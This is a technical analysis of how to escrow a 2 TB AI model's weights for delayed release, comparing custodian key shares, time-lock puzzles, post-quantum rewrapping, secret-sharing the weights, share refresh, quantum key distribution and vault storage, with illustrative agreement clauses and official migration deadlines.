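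A delay enforced by custodians needs no new public-key assumption, because there is no time-lock for an attacker to break. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, custodians can also release the weights as soon as the supplier leaves the market.

Karam and Youssef, in *A Time-Locked Message Capsule Platform Based on Threshold Networks*, point out that a trusted agent might read the message early, release the key at the wrong time, or never release it. The five-of-nine rule makes these failures less likely but can't prevent them. The 0.09 per cent chance of a lockout assumed that each custodian had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. If each custodian has the same independent chance of joining a plot to open the escrow early, the chance of early opening is also 0.09 per cent.

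The choice of custodians matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm, because a lockout becomes much more likely when custodians answer to the same government. If one government can order two of the nine to refuse, the weights stay locked only if at least three of the other seven fail, which has about a 2.6 per cent chance. If it can order four to refuse, a single failure among the other five is enough, and the chance rises to 41 per cent.

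Publishing the shares openly shows everyone which custodians kept their promise, but it also gives the data key to anyone with a harvested copy. To prevent this, the developer can give the beneficiary a random 256-bit number at the signing, mask the data key with it, and split the result into shares. The published shares are then useless to anyone without the number, and five corrupt custodians can't read the weights without the beneficiary's help. However, if the beneficiary loses the number, they can't decrypt the weights either.

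### What each route gives up

| Route | What enforces the delay | What the parties must trust | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice puzzle | Computation that has to run in sequence | A variant of learning with errors; a function nobody can speed up; a forecast of chip speeds | Published construction, no implementation found |
| Hash-chain puzzle | Computation that has to run in sequence | The hash function; a forecast of chip speeds | Simple enough to build now |
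| Threshold lattice date keys | Custodians release one key per date | Structured lattices; the dealer; at least five custodians to act and no five to collude | Algorithms and parameters, no live network found |
| Delay encryption | A long chain of isogenies | Pairings, which a quantum computer breaks | Unsuitable |
| Witness encryption | Proof that an event has happened | New and disputed assumptions | No practical general scheme |
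| Custodian shares | Custodians keep their promise | At least five custodians to act and no five to collude | Deployable now |

Custodian shares are the best choice for an escrow sealed in December 2026. They give up automatic release, but a custodian can partly replace it by running software that publishes its share on the date. The custodian's operator can switch that software off, but the operators of a date-key network can switch theirs off too. drand also warns that enough malicious nodes could compute all its future keys.

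The main advantage of a date-key network is that one key serves everyone who has locked something to that date. A custodian under pressure to block this escrow would have to withhold the key from all the others too, whereas it can withhold a share of a single data key without affecting anyone else. Custodians could get much the same protection now by inviting other depositors to use the custodians' key pairs for 31 December 2036, with the hybrid wrapping around each share. But an attacker could then collect the wrapped shares and try to decrypt them later, a risk that delivery by hand avoids. A developer that worries more about political pressure than about new mathematical attacks might reasonably accept that risk.

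## What can re-encryption and crypto-agility repair, and what can they not?

Over ten years, custodians can replace every algorithm an escrow uses. This protects the files they still control, but not copies an attacker took earlier. Forged release orders are easier to stop, because they work only while custodians still accept the old signatures.

### Three ways to change the keys

Rewrapping replaces the encryption around the data key and leaves the 2 TB of encrypted weights unchanged. In the worked example, each custodian unwraps its own 32-byte share with its old private key and wraps it again under a new scheme, so nobody assembles the data key. Moving all nine custodians from RSA to a hybrid wrapping produces about 17 kilobytes of new data.

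Re-encryption replaces the data key as well. A machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them under a new key, which takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second if it does both in one pass. Sending the result to nine custodians in turn takes about 40 hours at one gigabit per second. These times are short, but the machine handles the unencrypted weights years before the release. A developer that kept the original weights can encrypt them again on its own premises, but the custodians then have to trust that it used the same weights.

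Updatable encryption changes the data key without decrypting anything. Dan Boneh and colleagues proposed it in 2013. Suppose the developer encrypts block number *i* of the weights, *m*ᵢ, as

*c*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ + *F*(*k*, *i*),

where *k* is the data key and *F* is a function whose outputs look random. If *F* also satisfies *F*(*k*, *i*) + *F*(Δ, *i*) = *F*(*k* + Δ, *i*), a custodian can switch to a new key *k*′ using only the difference Δ = *k*′ − *k*, called the update token:

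*c*ᵢ + *F*(Δ, *i*) = *m*ᵢ + *F*(*k*′, *i*).

The custodian never sees *m*ᵢ or either key. But anyone with the old key and the token can add them to get the new key, so the token has to stay secret.

AES does not have this additive property. The simplest function that has it multiplies an elliptic-curve point by the key, so that *F*(*k*, *i*) = *kH*(*i*). An attacker who knows one block, such as the predictable opening of a model file, can subtract it from the ciphertext to get *kH*(*i*), then find *k* with Shor's algorithm. This version would therefore expose the layer of the escrow that quantum computers otherwise threaten least. It is also slow. At an assumed 50 microseconds per 32-byte block, one processor core would need about 36 days to update 2 TB. Lattice versions avoid the quantum attack, but they add small errors that accumulate with each update.

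Boneh and three colleagues published a faster version in 2020 that nests layers of ordinary symmetric encryption. More simply, a custodian can encrypt its stored copy again with AES-256 under a local key that it keeps offline. It can replace this outer layer at any time without changing the inner encryption, then check the result by removing the layer and comparing the file's fingerprint with the one the developer signed at deposit. At release, five shares and any one custodian's local key open the weights. If a custodian loses its local key, only its own copy becomes unreadable.

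### What the attacker already holds

The table assumes that someone eventually breaks the old wrapping but not the new one. "Wrapped shares" means at least five of the nine shares.

| Attacker already holds | Rewrapping | Re-encryption | Updatable encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Works if custodians delete the old wrapped shares | Works if they delete either the old wrapped shares or the old ciphertext | As for re-encryption, if the token stays secret |
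| Old ciphertext only | Works if they delete the old wrapped shares | Works if they delete the old wrapped shares | Works if they delete the old wrapped shares |
| Old wrapped shares only | Fails, because the same data key opens the current ciphertext | Works if they delete the old ciphertext | Works if they delete the old ciphertext and the token stays secret |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Re-encryption has its main advantage over rewrapping when the attacker holds only the wrapped shares. This is plausible, because an e-mail archive could easily contain a few kilobytes of wrapped shares but not the 2 TB file. An attacker who breaks RSA in 2033 could recover the data key from those shares and then steal the weights from whichever custodian has the weakest security. Rewrapping in 2030 would not prevent this, but re-encrypting under a new data key would. Adding an outer AES layer to every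 stored copy would also prevent it, without exposing the weights.

### A copy taken in 2028

Suppose the developer seals the escrow in December 2026 with RSA wrapping, and in 2028 an attacker copies the full package from one custodian. In 2030 all nine custodians rewrap their shares under the hybrid and destroy their RSA private keys. In 2033 someone builds a quantum computer that can break RSA.

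The attacker's package still has the 2026 wrapping, so the attacker can now open five of the shares and decrypt the weights, three years before the release date. The custodians' own files are secure throughout, and security auditors in 2032 could truthfully report that the escrow was fully post-quantum.

Re-encrypting in 2030 would give the same result, because the attacker's old data key still decrypts the old ciphertext they copied. Rewrapping in 2027 would have worked, provided the custodians had also removed the RSA-wrapped shares from every backup before the attacker arrived. The effective deadline for rewrapping is therefore the day an attacker makes the first copy, which the custodians may never learn. This is why migration time drops out of Mosca's inequality for an escrow.

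### Destroying keys and deleting copies

Destroying the custodians' RSA private keys in 2030 prevents a thief or a court from obtaining them afterward, so an attacker without a quantum computer cannot open the 2028 copy by stealing a key. It does not stop an attacker with a quantum computer, who can use Shor's algorithm to compute the private key from the public one.

Symmetric keys are different because they have no public counterpart. If a custodian's share is wrapped with a 256-bit AES key delivered by courier, and every holder destroys that key before anyone steals it, a copy of the wrapped share stays unreadable unless someone breaks AES. Destroying the old data key and all its shares after re-encryption protects an old ciphertext in the same way, but only if no copy of that key or its shares survives encrypted under a public key.

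A custodian's claim to have destroyed a key is more believable if the key was kept in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key internally and never reveals it. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that these devices can still back up their keys to other modules. The parties would therefore have to account for every backup too.

Nobody can prove that a custodian has deleted an ordinary file. A custodian can show that it has the file by hashing it with a random number the other parties have just chosen, but no similar test can rule out a hidden copy, because a custodian with one could answer every question exactly as an honest custodian would. Inspectors can watch a disk being shredded, but they cannot know whether someone copied the file earlier.

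### Forged release orders

Once a quantum computer can find the private key used to sign release orders, an attacker can sign an order naming itself as the recipient. If five custodians obey it, the attacker can decrypt the weights early, even if the developer wrapped the shares perfectly or delivered them by hand.

Recordings of old orders don't help the attacker, because a forged order works only if the custodians act on it, and they can stop accepting the old signatures before it is forged. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* draws the same distinction between encryption and signatures, but Google now prioritizes authentication in its remaining migration work.

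Adding a post-quantum signature scheme is not enough if custodians still accept signatures from the old one. The US Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) counts a system as quantum-resistant only after its operators have removed the vulnerable algorithms. It also warns that attackers could forge signatures on software updates. In an escrow, a forged update could replace the program that checks release orders, so custodians have to migrate their update systems too.

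With a five-of-nine rule, the escrow is safe from forged orders once five custodians have switched, because the other four have too few shares. A new escrow can avoid the race by requiring post-quantum signatures from the start. One sensible choice is to require two on every order, one from ML-DSA and one from SLH-DSA, a standard built on hash functions. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the head of the White House budget office, calls SLH-DSA a robust fallback because it doesn't depend on lattices or codes. SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to produce, but that hardly matters for an order signed once in ten years.

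The developer's signature on the fingerprint of the deposited file needs separate treatment. If someone breaks that signature scheme in 2033, the beneficiary can't rely on the signature in 2036 to tell the real file from a substitute. The simplest solution is for the beneficiary and every custodian to keep their own copies of the 32-byte fingerprint from the day of deposit.

### What NIST means by crypto-agility

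Barker and colleagues, writing for NIST, define crypto-agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure "while preserving security and ongoing operations". They kept this definition in their June 2026 update. According to Vought, an agile system in practice lets administrators choose algorithms in a configuration file and can manage both old and new types of key.

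Replacing an algorithm usually takes a long time. NIST standardised AES in 2001 to succeed an older cipher, Triple DES, but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. Barker and colleagues explain that operators keep old algorithms because they fear cutting off someone who still needs them. If two systems can negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker may trick them into choosing a weak one, which is called a downgrade attack.

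The paper says that algorithms rarely fail without warning. That was reasonable in December 2025, although SIKE had been broken within weeks of advancing in NIST's competition. AI models have since become much better at cryptanalysis. After the November lattice results, MeriTalk reported that the Cryptography Incident Review Group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to build systems that can replace algorithms quickly. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that the test of readiness is how quickly an organisation can respond when recommendations change.

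Replacing an algorithm quickly matters less for data that someone has already copied. Barker and colleagues say that organisations need a mechanism for handling stored encrypted data when they change algorithms, but do not specify one. Their advice on hardware that nobody can update is more useful to an escrow. They suggest building in the most conservative version of each cryptographic function. Nobody can update a harvested copy either, so the same reasoning favours using the strongest available wrapping when the weights are sealed.

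For an escrow, agility also means keeping old algorithms usable. Operators are usually supposed to remove them, but custodians must still be able to run the 2026 wrapping and AES-GCM software in 2036. Barker and colleagues describe a policy that blocks new encryption with an old algorithm but still allows decryption, so that people can read stored files. Custodians could adopt this policy only for shares and weights, so that it doesn't let them accept old signatures.

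### Migration among rivals

NIST's guidance assumes an organisation where a responsible official can order a change, but an escrow has no such official. The supplier, the beneficiary and nine custodians may have opposing interests, and some may answer to governments with their own codebreakers.

If every party had to agree to a migration, any one of them could veto it, and a state with a secret attack on the old wrapping would have good reason to do so. Letting one national agency decide would also be a problem, because the agency could belong to the supplier's own government, as NIST would if the supplier were American. Letting each custodian rewrap its own share without permission is safer, because the custodian learns nothing new and the other eight shares are unchanged.

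An attacker needs five old wrapped shares, so the escrow is still protected if one custodian refuses to rewrap, but exposed if five refuse. Removing a custodian makes a lockout more likely. If release still needs five, the chance rises from 0.09 per cent to 0.5 per cent with eight custodians and 2.6 per cent with seven, so the parties should name substitutes in advance. The remaining custodians can use share refresh to issue new shares that do not work with the one the refuser kept.

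Rewrapping can also cause a lockout. If all nine custodians use the same faulty program and then destroy their old private keys, they could lose the data key. If no more than four migrate at once, the other five can still open the escrow.

Re-encryption gives a dishonest party more opportunities to cheat. Whoever prepares the machine could add software that copies the weights, and a developer that encrypts its own originals could substitute a weaker model. In October 2036, a supplier that no longer wanted to deliver could announce a weakness in the encryption, demand re-encryption and dispute the results until the release date had passed.

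To show that the weights have not changed, the developer can deposit a fingerprint of the unencrypted weights at the start, after an inspector has checked the weights. During re-encryption, an offline machine decrypts the old file and checks the result against that fingerprint. It then encrypts the weights under the new key, decrypts the new file and repeats the check. Observers from both sides have to trust the machine and its software.

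A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust by convincing the custodians that two ciphertexts contain the same weights, without revealing anything else. But the proof would have to cover about 250 billion AES computations, 125 billion for each file. If one machine could prove 10,000 per second, it would need about 290 days. The developer could divide the work among many machines, but an outer AES layer would usually avoid the problem with much less computation.

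### Clauses an agreement would need (analysis)

These clauses are analysis and do not come from an existing treaty or from official guidance. The time limits are illustrative.

1. Any custodian may rewrap its own share at any time, using a scheme on an agreed list. Every custodian must do so within 90 days if standards bodies in two different countries withdraw a scheme it uses, or if an agreed panel of cryptographers calls for a change.
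2. No more than four custodians migrate at once. Each must open its rewrapped share successfully before destroying the old private key.
3. A custodian that misses the deadline loses its role to a substitute named at the signing.
4. Re-encryption needs the consent of the developer, the beneficiary and five custodians. Observers from both sides check the new file against the fingerprint from the deposit.
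5. Migration never postpones release. If a release falls due while one is under way, the custodians use the last package that passed its tests. Nobody may start a re-encryption in the final year.
6. Custodians accept a release order only if it carries both agreed signatures. The parties confirm any change to the accepted algorithms in person.
7. Custodians record every copy of the ciphertext and wrapped shares, and certify in writing when they delete one.
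8. A party that learns of a practical attack on a scheme in use tells the others within seven days. If the original wrapping breaks, the agreement states whether the beneficiary receives the weights early.

Clause 6 requires in-person meetings because an attacker who can forge release orders could also forge an order to accept weaker signatures. Clause 7 creates legal liability for false statements about deletion, which is the most an agreement can do when nobody can verify the deletion.

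The last clause is the hardest to enforce, because an intelligence agency is unlikely to tell a rival about a secret attack, whatever its government has signed. Releasing the weights early after a break would at least spare the beneficiary from waiting while an outsider has them. But it would give the beneficiary a reason to exaggerate every new result, so the panel of cryptographers should decide whether a break has happened.

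### Do the official deadlines suit an escrow?

Governments have set their deadlines for large organisations that run many systems. The June executive order sets separate dates for key establishment and signatures in the most important civilian systems, and Vought's memo adds a later date for the rest. NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* gives three British milestones. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the agency left them unchanged after the lattice results. European Union members agreed their own roadmap in June 2025. *Google Cloud’s 2029 Quantum-Security Roadmap* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Google's target covers its whole cloud service.

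| Systems | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most important US civilian systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | White House |
| Other US civilian systems | 2035 | Vought |
| US Department of War systems | Able to use post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, using it by the end of 2031 | Department of War |
| US national security systems | New purchases from 2027, equipment capable by 2030, all systems by 2031 | Stern |
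| British organisations | Plan by 2028, highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | NCSC |
| High-risk systems in the EU | End of 2030, with medium-risk systems by 2035 | EU roadmap |
| Google | 2029 | Google |

Some of these dates have exceptions. According to Stern's NSA slides, particular products may have their own timetables, and *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* gives a date of 2033 for operating systems and cloud services.

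Most of these deadlines come too late for the escrow's wrapping. If the developer used RSA in December 2026 and the custodians kept to Google's schedule, an attacker would have up to three years to copy the RSA-wrapped shares, or up to nine under the British schedule. Vought tells agencies to give priority to data that will still be sensitive in 2030. That includes the escrowed weights, but they have to be protected by the time they are sealed. The NSA's rule for new purchases comes closest to meeting that deadline because it bars new systems from starting with old encryption, but it begins in 2027, just after the sealing.

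A 2031 deadline for signatures would work if no capable quantum computer existed by then, which is likely but not certain. Large organisations need the time to replace certificates on thousands of devices. Nine custodians with a new system do not have this problem and can use post-quantum signatures from the first day.

Official guidance also conflicts with the advice to deliver shares by hand. Vought tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. Outside its most secure equipment, the Department of War won't count pre-shared keys as quantum-resistant, and it plans to phase out most uses by the end of 2030. One of its concerns is that a migration could give more people or network points access to keys. This is reasonable for a large network, but much less so for nine shares that couriers deliver once. Still, a custodian that must follow these rules should get an exemption before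 the sealing, or receive its share under the hybrid.

Stern lists 2035 as NIST's proposed date for disallowing quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms. This could cause trouble at the opening in 2036, because custodians would have to run one of those algorithms, X25519, to recover their shares from the hybrid wrapping. The agreement should therefore require each custodian to secure permission to keep using X25519 for decryption and to keep equipment that can still run it.

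## Can the escrow do without computational assumptions, or keep its ciphertext from being copied?

The escrow can do without computational assumptions, at least for stored data, if the developer splits the weights themselves among the custodians. An attacker with fewer than five shares then learns nothing, whatever computer it has, a property called information-theoretic security. This protection ends once five shares leak, and delivering 2 TB shares securely is harder than storing them. Copying is harder to rule out, though vaults and limits on outgoing data can make it slow and easy to notice.

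### How secret sharing hides a secret

A small version of Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme can be worked by hand. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 10, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer hides the secret, 7, in a line with a random slope of 3, using arithmetic modulo 11:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11).

The custodians receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. The first two can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from *f*(1) to get *f*(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

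The first custodian knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. The developer chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing can narrow them down. A thief with four shares from a five-of-nine scheme is in the same position, because for each possible secret, exactly one polynomial of degree four fits both that secret and the stolen shares.

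### Sharing the key or sharing the weights

A developer who splits only the 32-byte data key into shares still depends on AES, because an attacker with the 2 TB ciphertext can attack the cipher without the shares.

Secret-sharing the weights removes that assumption. The developer cuts the file into small blocks, makes each block the constant term of its own polynomial, and gives each custodian one point from every polynomial. Each share is then as large as the file, so nine shares take up 18 TB. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) explains that perfect secrecy makes this size unavoidable. At $1 per terabyte per month, ten years of storage costs $2,160. The ordinary escrow costs the same if each custodian keeps a full copy of the ciphertext.

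Each custodian holds only 2 TB of random numbers that can never be read on their own, so a government that controls one custodian no longer has the complete ciphertext.

Each block needs four random coefficients, so the developer must generate 8 TB of random numbers. At one gigabit per second, a hardware generator would take about 18 hours. The numbers must come from a physical process, and *POTSHARDS* (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007) suggests radioactive decay or thermal noise. If the developer used AES to stretch a short seed into 8 TB, the escrow would again depend on the computational assumption that sharing was meant to remove.

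The beneficiary also needs to recognise false shares. In *Physalia* (Giuliari and Wüst, 2026), the data's owner signs every share with a newly generated key, puts the matching public key in each share, and deletes the signing key. In a five-of-nine scheme, the beneficiary relies on the public key that appears in at least five shares, so the scheme can tolerate four false ones. The escrow should use a post-quantum signature. If that signature were broken, an attacker could spoil the recovery but could not read the weights.

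### What smaller shares give up

Ramp schemes, also called packed secret sharing, save space by hiding several blocks in one polynomial. With two blocks per polynomial, each share shrinks to 1 TB and the total to 9 TB, and any five shares still recover the file. However, the file stays completely secret only if a thief steals no more than three shares. A fourth gives the thief an equation linking the two blocks in every pair, which amounts to half the information in the file. With three blocks per polynomial, the total falls to 6 TB and the leak begins at the third stolen share.

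Using two blocks per polynomial would save $1,080 over ten years, which is a poor reason to weaken an AI model's protection.

Computational secret sharing reduces the total to about 3.6 TB, but it relies on a cipher again. Smith and colleagues describe AONT-RS, a scheme sold by the storage company Cleversafe. The scheme encrypts the file, masks the key with a hash of the entire ciphertext, and spreads the result across several sites. A thief who lacks part of the ciphertext cannot compute the hash, so they cannot recover the key. But if someone breaks the cipher or the hash, even one share can reveal plaintext.

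### Refreshing the shares

A thief who robbed a different custodian every two years would collect five shares in ten years. Proactive refresh defends against this by having the custodians periodically add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, which changes their shares but not the secret.

In the small example, they might add 5*x* to the line. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, while the secret remains 7. A thief who combined the first custodian's old share, 10, with the second's new share, 1, would calculate 8 instead of 7. Because the added slope is random, such a mixed pair fits every possible secret equally well.

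In *Pivot* (2026), a protocol for servers that share a key, every server contributes its own random polynomial, so no single party has to choose the added polynomial. The servers must agree on when to switch to the new shares and then erase the old ones.

Tasdighi and Alléaume (2026), in *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage*, give a formula for the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that a given custodian loses its share to a thief during one period. For a five-of-nine scheme, the chance that a thief gets enough shares in that period is

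*P* = Σ C(9, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* custodians from nine. Over *N* periods, the chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*. Suppose each custodian has a one-in-ten chance of losing its share over ten years. Without refresh, the thief succeeds about once in 1,100 cases. With yearly refresh, *p* is about 1 per cent per period and the thief succeeds about once in 6.5 million.

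The real benefit is probably much smaller, because the formula treats thefts as independent. A flaw in software that all nine custodians use could expose five shares in one week, and refresh would not help. Refresh also relies on custodians erasing old shares, which nobody can verify. If they keep yearly backups, a thief who robs five of them in five different years may find a 2027 share each time.

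Like rewrapping, refresh does not protect a complete set of wrapped shares that an attacker has already copied. Recorded updates can also let an attacker calculate a new share from an old one. In the example, a thief who has the first custodian's old share, 10, and learns that its update was 5 can calculate the new share, 4.

### Delivering the shares

To refresh their shares without a central dealer, each of the nine custodians sends an update to the other eight. These 72 messages total about 2.3 kilobytes if the custodians hold shares of a data key, and 144 TB if they hold shares of the weights. *SAFE* (Buchmann, Dessouky and colleagues, 2020) called archives of this kind "prohibitively costly and impractical", partly because every pair of custodians needs a channel that no computer can break. Nine custodians would need 36 such channels.

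A central dealer reduces the traffic. In *MULTISS* (2025), the owner of the data generates the zero-constant polynomial, and nobody has to reassemble the secret. If the developer did this for the weights, it would send nine updates of 2 TB each, or 18 TB in total. The custodians would have to trust the developer to delete its copy of the updates.

The parties can send this material without relying on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. A courier can carry it on a disk, or the parties can mask it with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Somebody still has to deliver the pad beforehand. Nine yearly refreshes of a shared data key would use only about 21 kilobytes of pad, so couriers could deliver the whole supply at the signing. A pad for the weights would be as large as the updates, so couriers might as well carry the updates themselves.

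The third option is quantum key distribution (QKD), which lets two parties create a one-time pad remotely. They exchange light in quantum states over optical fibre. An eavesdropper who measures the light disturbs it, so the parties can estimate how much has leaked and distil a secret key from the rest. They also have to authenticate each other, but a signature is enough if nobody can forge it during the exchange.

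QKD is slow and works only over limited distances. The table shows how long one 2 TB share would take at rates from two papers. Tasdighi and Alléaume's rates are the upper ends of their ranges and apply to very short links, so a real link would be slower.

| Channel | Rate | Time for one 2 TB share | Maximum distance of a direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| QKD in the Tokyo network, 2017 | 40 kilobits per second | 12.7 years | Varies by link |
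| QKD with single-photon detectors | 500 kilobits per second | 1 year | About 280 km |
| Faster, short-range QKD | 10 megabits per second | 19 days | About 95 km |
| Courier with a disk, assuming a one-day trip | 185 megabits per second on average | 1 day | None |

Custodians on different continents would need intermediate stations to relay the keys, and would have to trust every station. Tasdighi and Alléaume put the equipment for a single link at roughly $100,000 to $200,000 over ten years, excluding fibre rental. A Japanese archive that NEC helped build used QKD only within about 100 km of Tokyo. Elsewhere it used a symmetric cipher with random numbers shared in advance. That cipher is believed to resist quantum computers but still relies on a computational assumption.

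Couriers are clearly better for nine deliveries in 2026. To stop a courier from copying a disk, the developer can use two couriers for each share, as it would for a key share.

### What long-term archives have achieved

Researchers have built several archives that use secret sharing and are designed to protect data for decades. POTSHARDS, described by Storer and colleagues in 2007, splits each piece of data into two parts, both needed to recover the data, then shares each part among three archives so that any two can recover that part. It stores six bytes for every byte of data. With sixteen archives on a local network, it stored data at 2.86 MB per second and retrieved it at 4.66 MB per second. At those speeds, depositing 2 TB would take about eight days and retrieving it about five.

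The researchers also deleted one archive and rebuilt it from the others at 14.5 MB per second. Each surviving archive masked its contribution with random numbers, so none had to reveal its data to the others. At that speed, replacing a lost 2 TB share would take about a day and a half. POTSHARDS had no way to refresh its shares, which Storer and colleagues left to future work.

*LINCOS* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that added both refresh and QKD. The system spread documents over four sites in the Tokyo network, any three of which could recover them. Preparing enough key to send 1 GB to each site took 2.3 days. With a refresh every two years, the system could protect at most 158 GB, less than a tenth of the example model. Braun and colleagues expected QKD to reach one megabit per second within four to five years, which would raise the limit to about 4 TB.

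The refresh used by Braun and colleagues is also unsuitable for an escrow. The document's owner retrieved the shares, reassembled the document and shared it again, so an escrow doing the same would assemble the complete weights every two years. Braun and colleagues planned to replace this procedure with a protocol that doesn't involve the owner.

With nine custodians, the later system SAFE needs nine secure channels instead of 36, because every share passes through one protected processor, called a trusted execution environment. Tasdighi and Alléaume report that SAFE took 260 seconds to share, refresh and reconstruct 30 MB on a desktop computer with a five-of-nine rule. If the time grows in proportion to the data, 2 TB would take about 200 days. Better software could reduce that greatly, since Giuliari and Wüst process tens of gigabits per second with computational sharing.

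For rival states, SAFE's central processor is a bigger drawback than its speed. The processor handles the unencrypted data, so anyone who compromised it at the right moment could take the weights without stealing from five custodians. Tasdighi and Alléaume acknowledge that researchers have published attacks on SGX, one of the best-known processors of this type.

No system in this group has shared and refreshed a 2 TB file across national borders. Depositing the shares once by courier avoids most of the difficulty, because the mathematics of sharing is simple and the network has been the slow part. The parties would then have to either deliver nine disks every year to refresh the shares or accept the risk that a thief slowly collects five of them.

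### Making the file hard to copy

If the developer keeps ordinary encryption, the escrow can still try to stop attackers from getting the ciphertext. The custodians don't need to read it before the release, so they can store it on disks in a vault with no network connection. Smith and colleagues note that removable media kept offline are harder to attack remotely than online disks. An outsider then has to enter the vault to get the ciphertext, and seals applied by both sides could show that someone has been inside.

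Ageing storage makes it harder to keep the ciphertext from being copied. Braun and colleagues give two years as the typical service interval for storage hardware, so custodians might open the vault several times before 2036, and each transfer to a new disk gives someone a chance to make an extra copy. Smith and colleagues describe glass as an archival medium that needs very little maintenance and can last for millennia. Custodians could leave a glass copy sealed for the whole term if they could buy one and be sure they could read it in 2036.

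Separating the ciphertext from the key shares adds another barrier. In the worked example, each custodian may hold the whole package. If three vault operators held the ciphertext and nine other custodians held only key shares, someone who broke the wrapping would get the data key but have no ciphertext to decrypt with it. The separation fails if one government controls both a vault and enough key custodians, or if it has a copy made before the deposit.

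A custodian that needs to keep the ciphertext online can limit how much data leaves the building. At 100 MB per day, removing 2 TB would take about 55 years, compared with four and a half hours over an unrestricted gigabit link. The custodian could still prove that the file exists without exceeding the limit. In POTSHARDS, for example, archives check one another by exchanging signatures of about four bytes, each computed from a few megabytes of data. But the limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and it does not protect a 32-byte key share, which is small enough to send without exceeding it.

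### Forcing a thief to take the whole file

The data key is also a problem because it is so small. Leaking it opens every copy of the ciphertext, including those attackers harvested years earlier. Giuliari and Wüst call the amount of data that someone must send to give an outsider access the "redistribution bandwidth". For the escrow, this is 32 bytes if the outsider already has the ciphertext. If the developer secret-shares the weights instead, there is no key to leak and the amount rises to about 2 TB, more than 60 billion times as much.

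Physalia itself would be a poor choice for an escrow because it puts the shares in public storage, each encrypted under a server's public key, where an attacker could harvest all of them. Giuliari and Wüst say that servers can instead store the shares directly, and an escrow should use that version.

POTSHARDS forces a thief to take more data than the file contains. Each stored piece points only to a group of *R* possible next pieces, while the legitimate user keeps an exact index. If recovery takes *m* pieces, a thief without the index has to request *R*^(*m* − 1)/2 pieces on average. With groups of 1,000 and three pieces, that is 500,000 requests, and many would be for pieces that don't exist, which should raise an alarm. This protects one document hidden among millions, but it would help much less in an escrow, where the thief wants the only large file.

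Size also protects AI weights less than it protects most files, because models can usually run with less precise numbers. A thief who robbed five custodians could leave behind the least significant bits of every weight. The developer could prevent this by scrambling the file before splitting it into shares, using an all-or-nothing transform like the one in AONT-RS, so that reading any part requires having all of it. If someone later broke the transform, a thief could take less data but would still need five shares.

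### Do fewer copies make the promise weaker?

The beneficiary could object that every measure against copying also helps a supplier that wants to avoid delivering. A fire or a court order can put the ciphertext out of reach if it is held in one vault, while nine copies in nine countries are hard to destroy. Libraries that want to preserve public documents, by contrast, use systems such as LOCKSS, which Storer and colleagues describe, where many archives keep copies and compare them with no attempt at secrecy.

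Accidents alone don't justify nine copies. If each storage site has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing by 2036, keeping copies at three sites leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the file. Adding the 0.09 per cent chance that too few key shares survive brings the total risk of a lockout to about 0.19 per cent.

Deliberate refusal is a greater concern. A government that can give orders to two of the three vaults can block the release if the third fails, which has a 10 per cent chance. If it controls all three, it can keep the weights locked even if all nine key custodians want to release them. Letting the beneficiary hold one copy would prevent this, but the beneficiary has as much reason as anyone to break the encryption early.

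| Design | Total stored | What a thief needs | What keeps the weights locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ciphertext copies, key shared five-of-nine | 18 TB | Any one copy, plus five key shares or a break of AES | Five missing key shares, or the loss of all nine copies |
| Three vaulted copies, key shared five-of-nine | 6 TB | A copy from a vault, plus five key shares or a break of AES | Five missing key shares, or the loss of all three copies |
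| Weights shared five-of-nine | 18 TB | Five shares of 2 TB from the same period | Five missing shares |
| Weights shared five-of-nine, two blocks per polynomial | 9 TB | Five shares of 1 TB from the same period; four reveal half the information | Five missing shares |

The objection therefore holds against keeping the whole ciphertext in a few vaults, but it is much weaker against splitting the weights into shares. If the weights are split, no custodian holds a file worth harvesting, and it still takes five missing shares to block the release, as with a shared key.

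A 2 TB share is easier to lose than a 32-byte one, which fits on a sheet of paper. Each custodian can guard against this by keeping a second copy of its own share in another building. A thief who finds both copies still has only one share. The backup does not help if the custodian refuses to cooperate, but a supplier able to make five custodians destroy their shares of the weights could also make them destroy their shares of a key.
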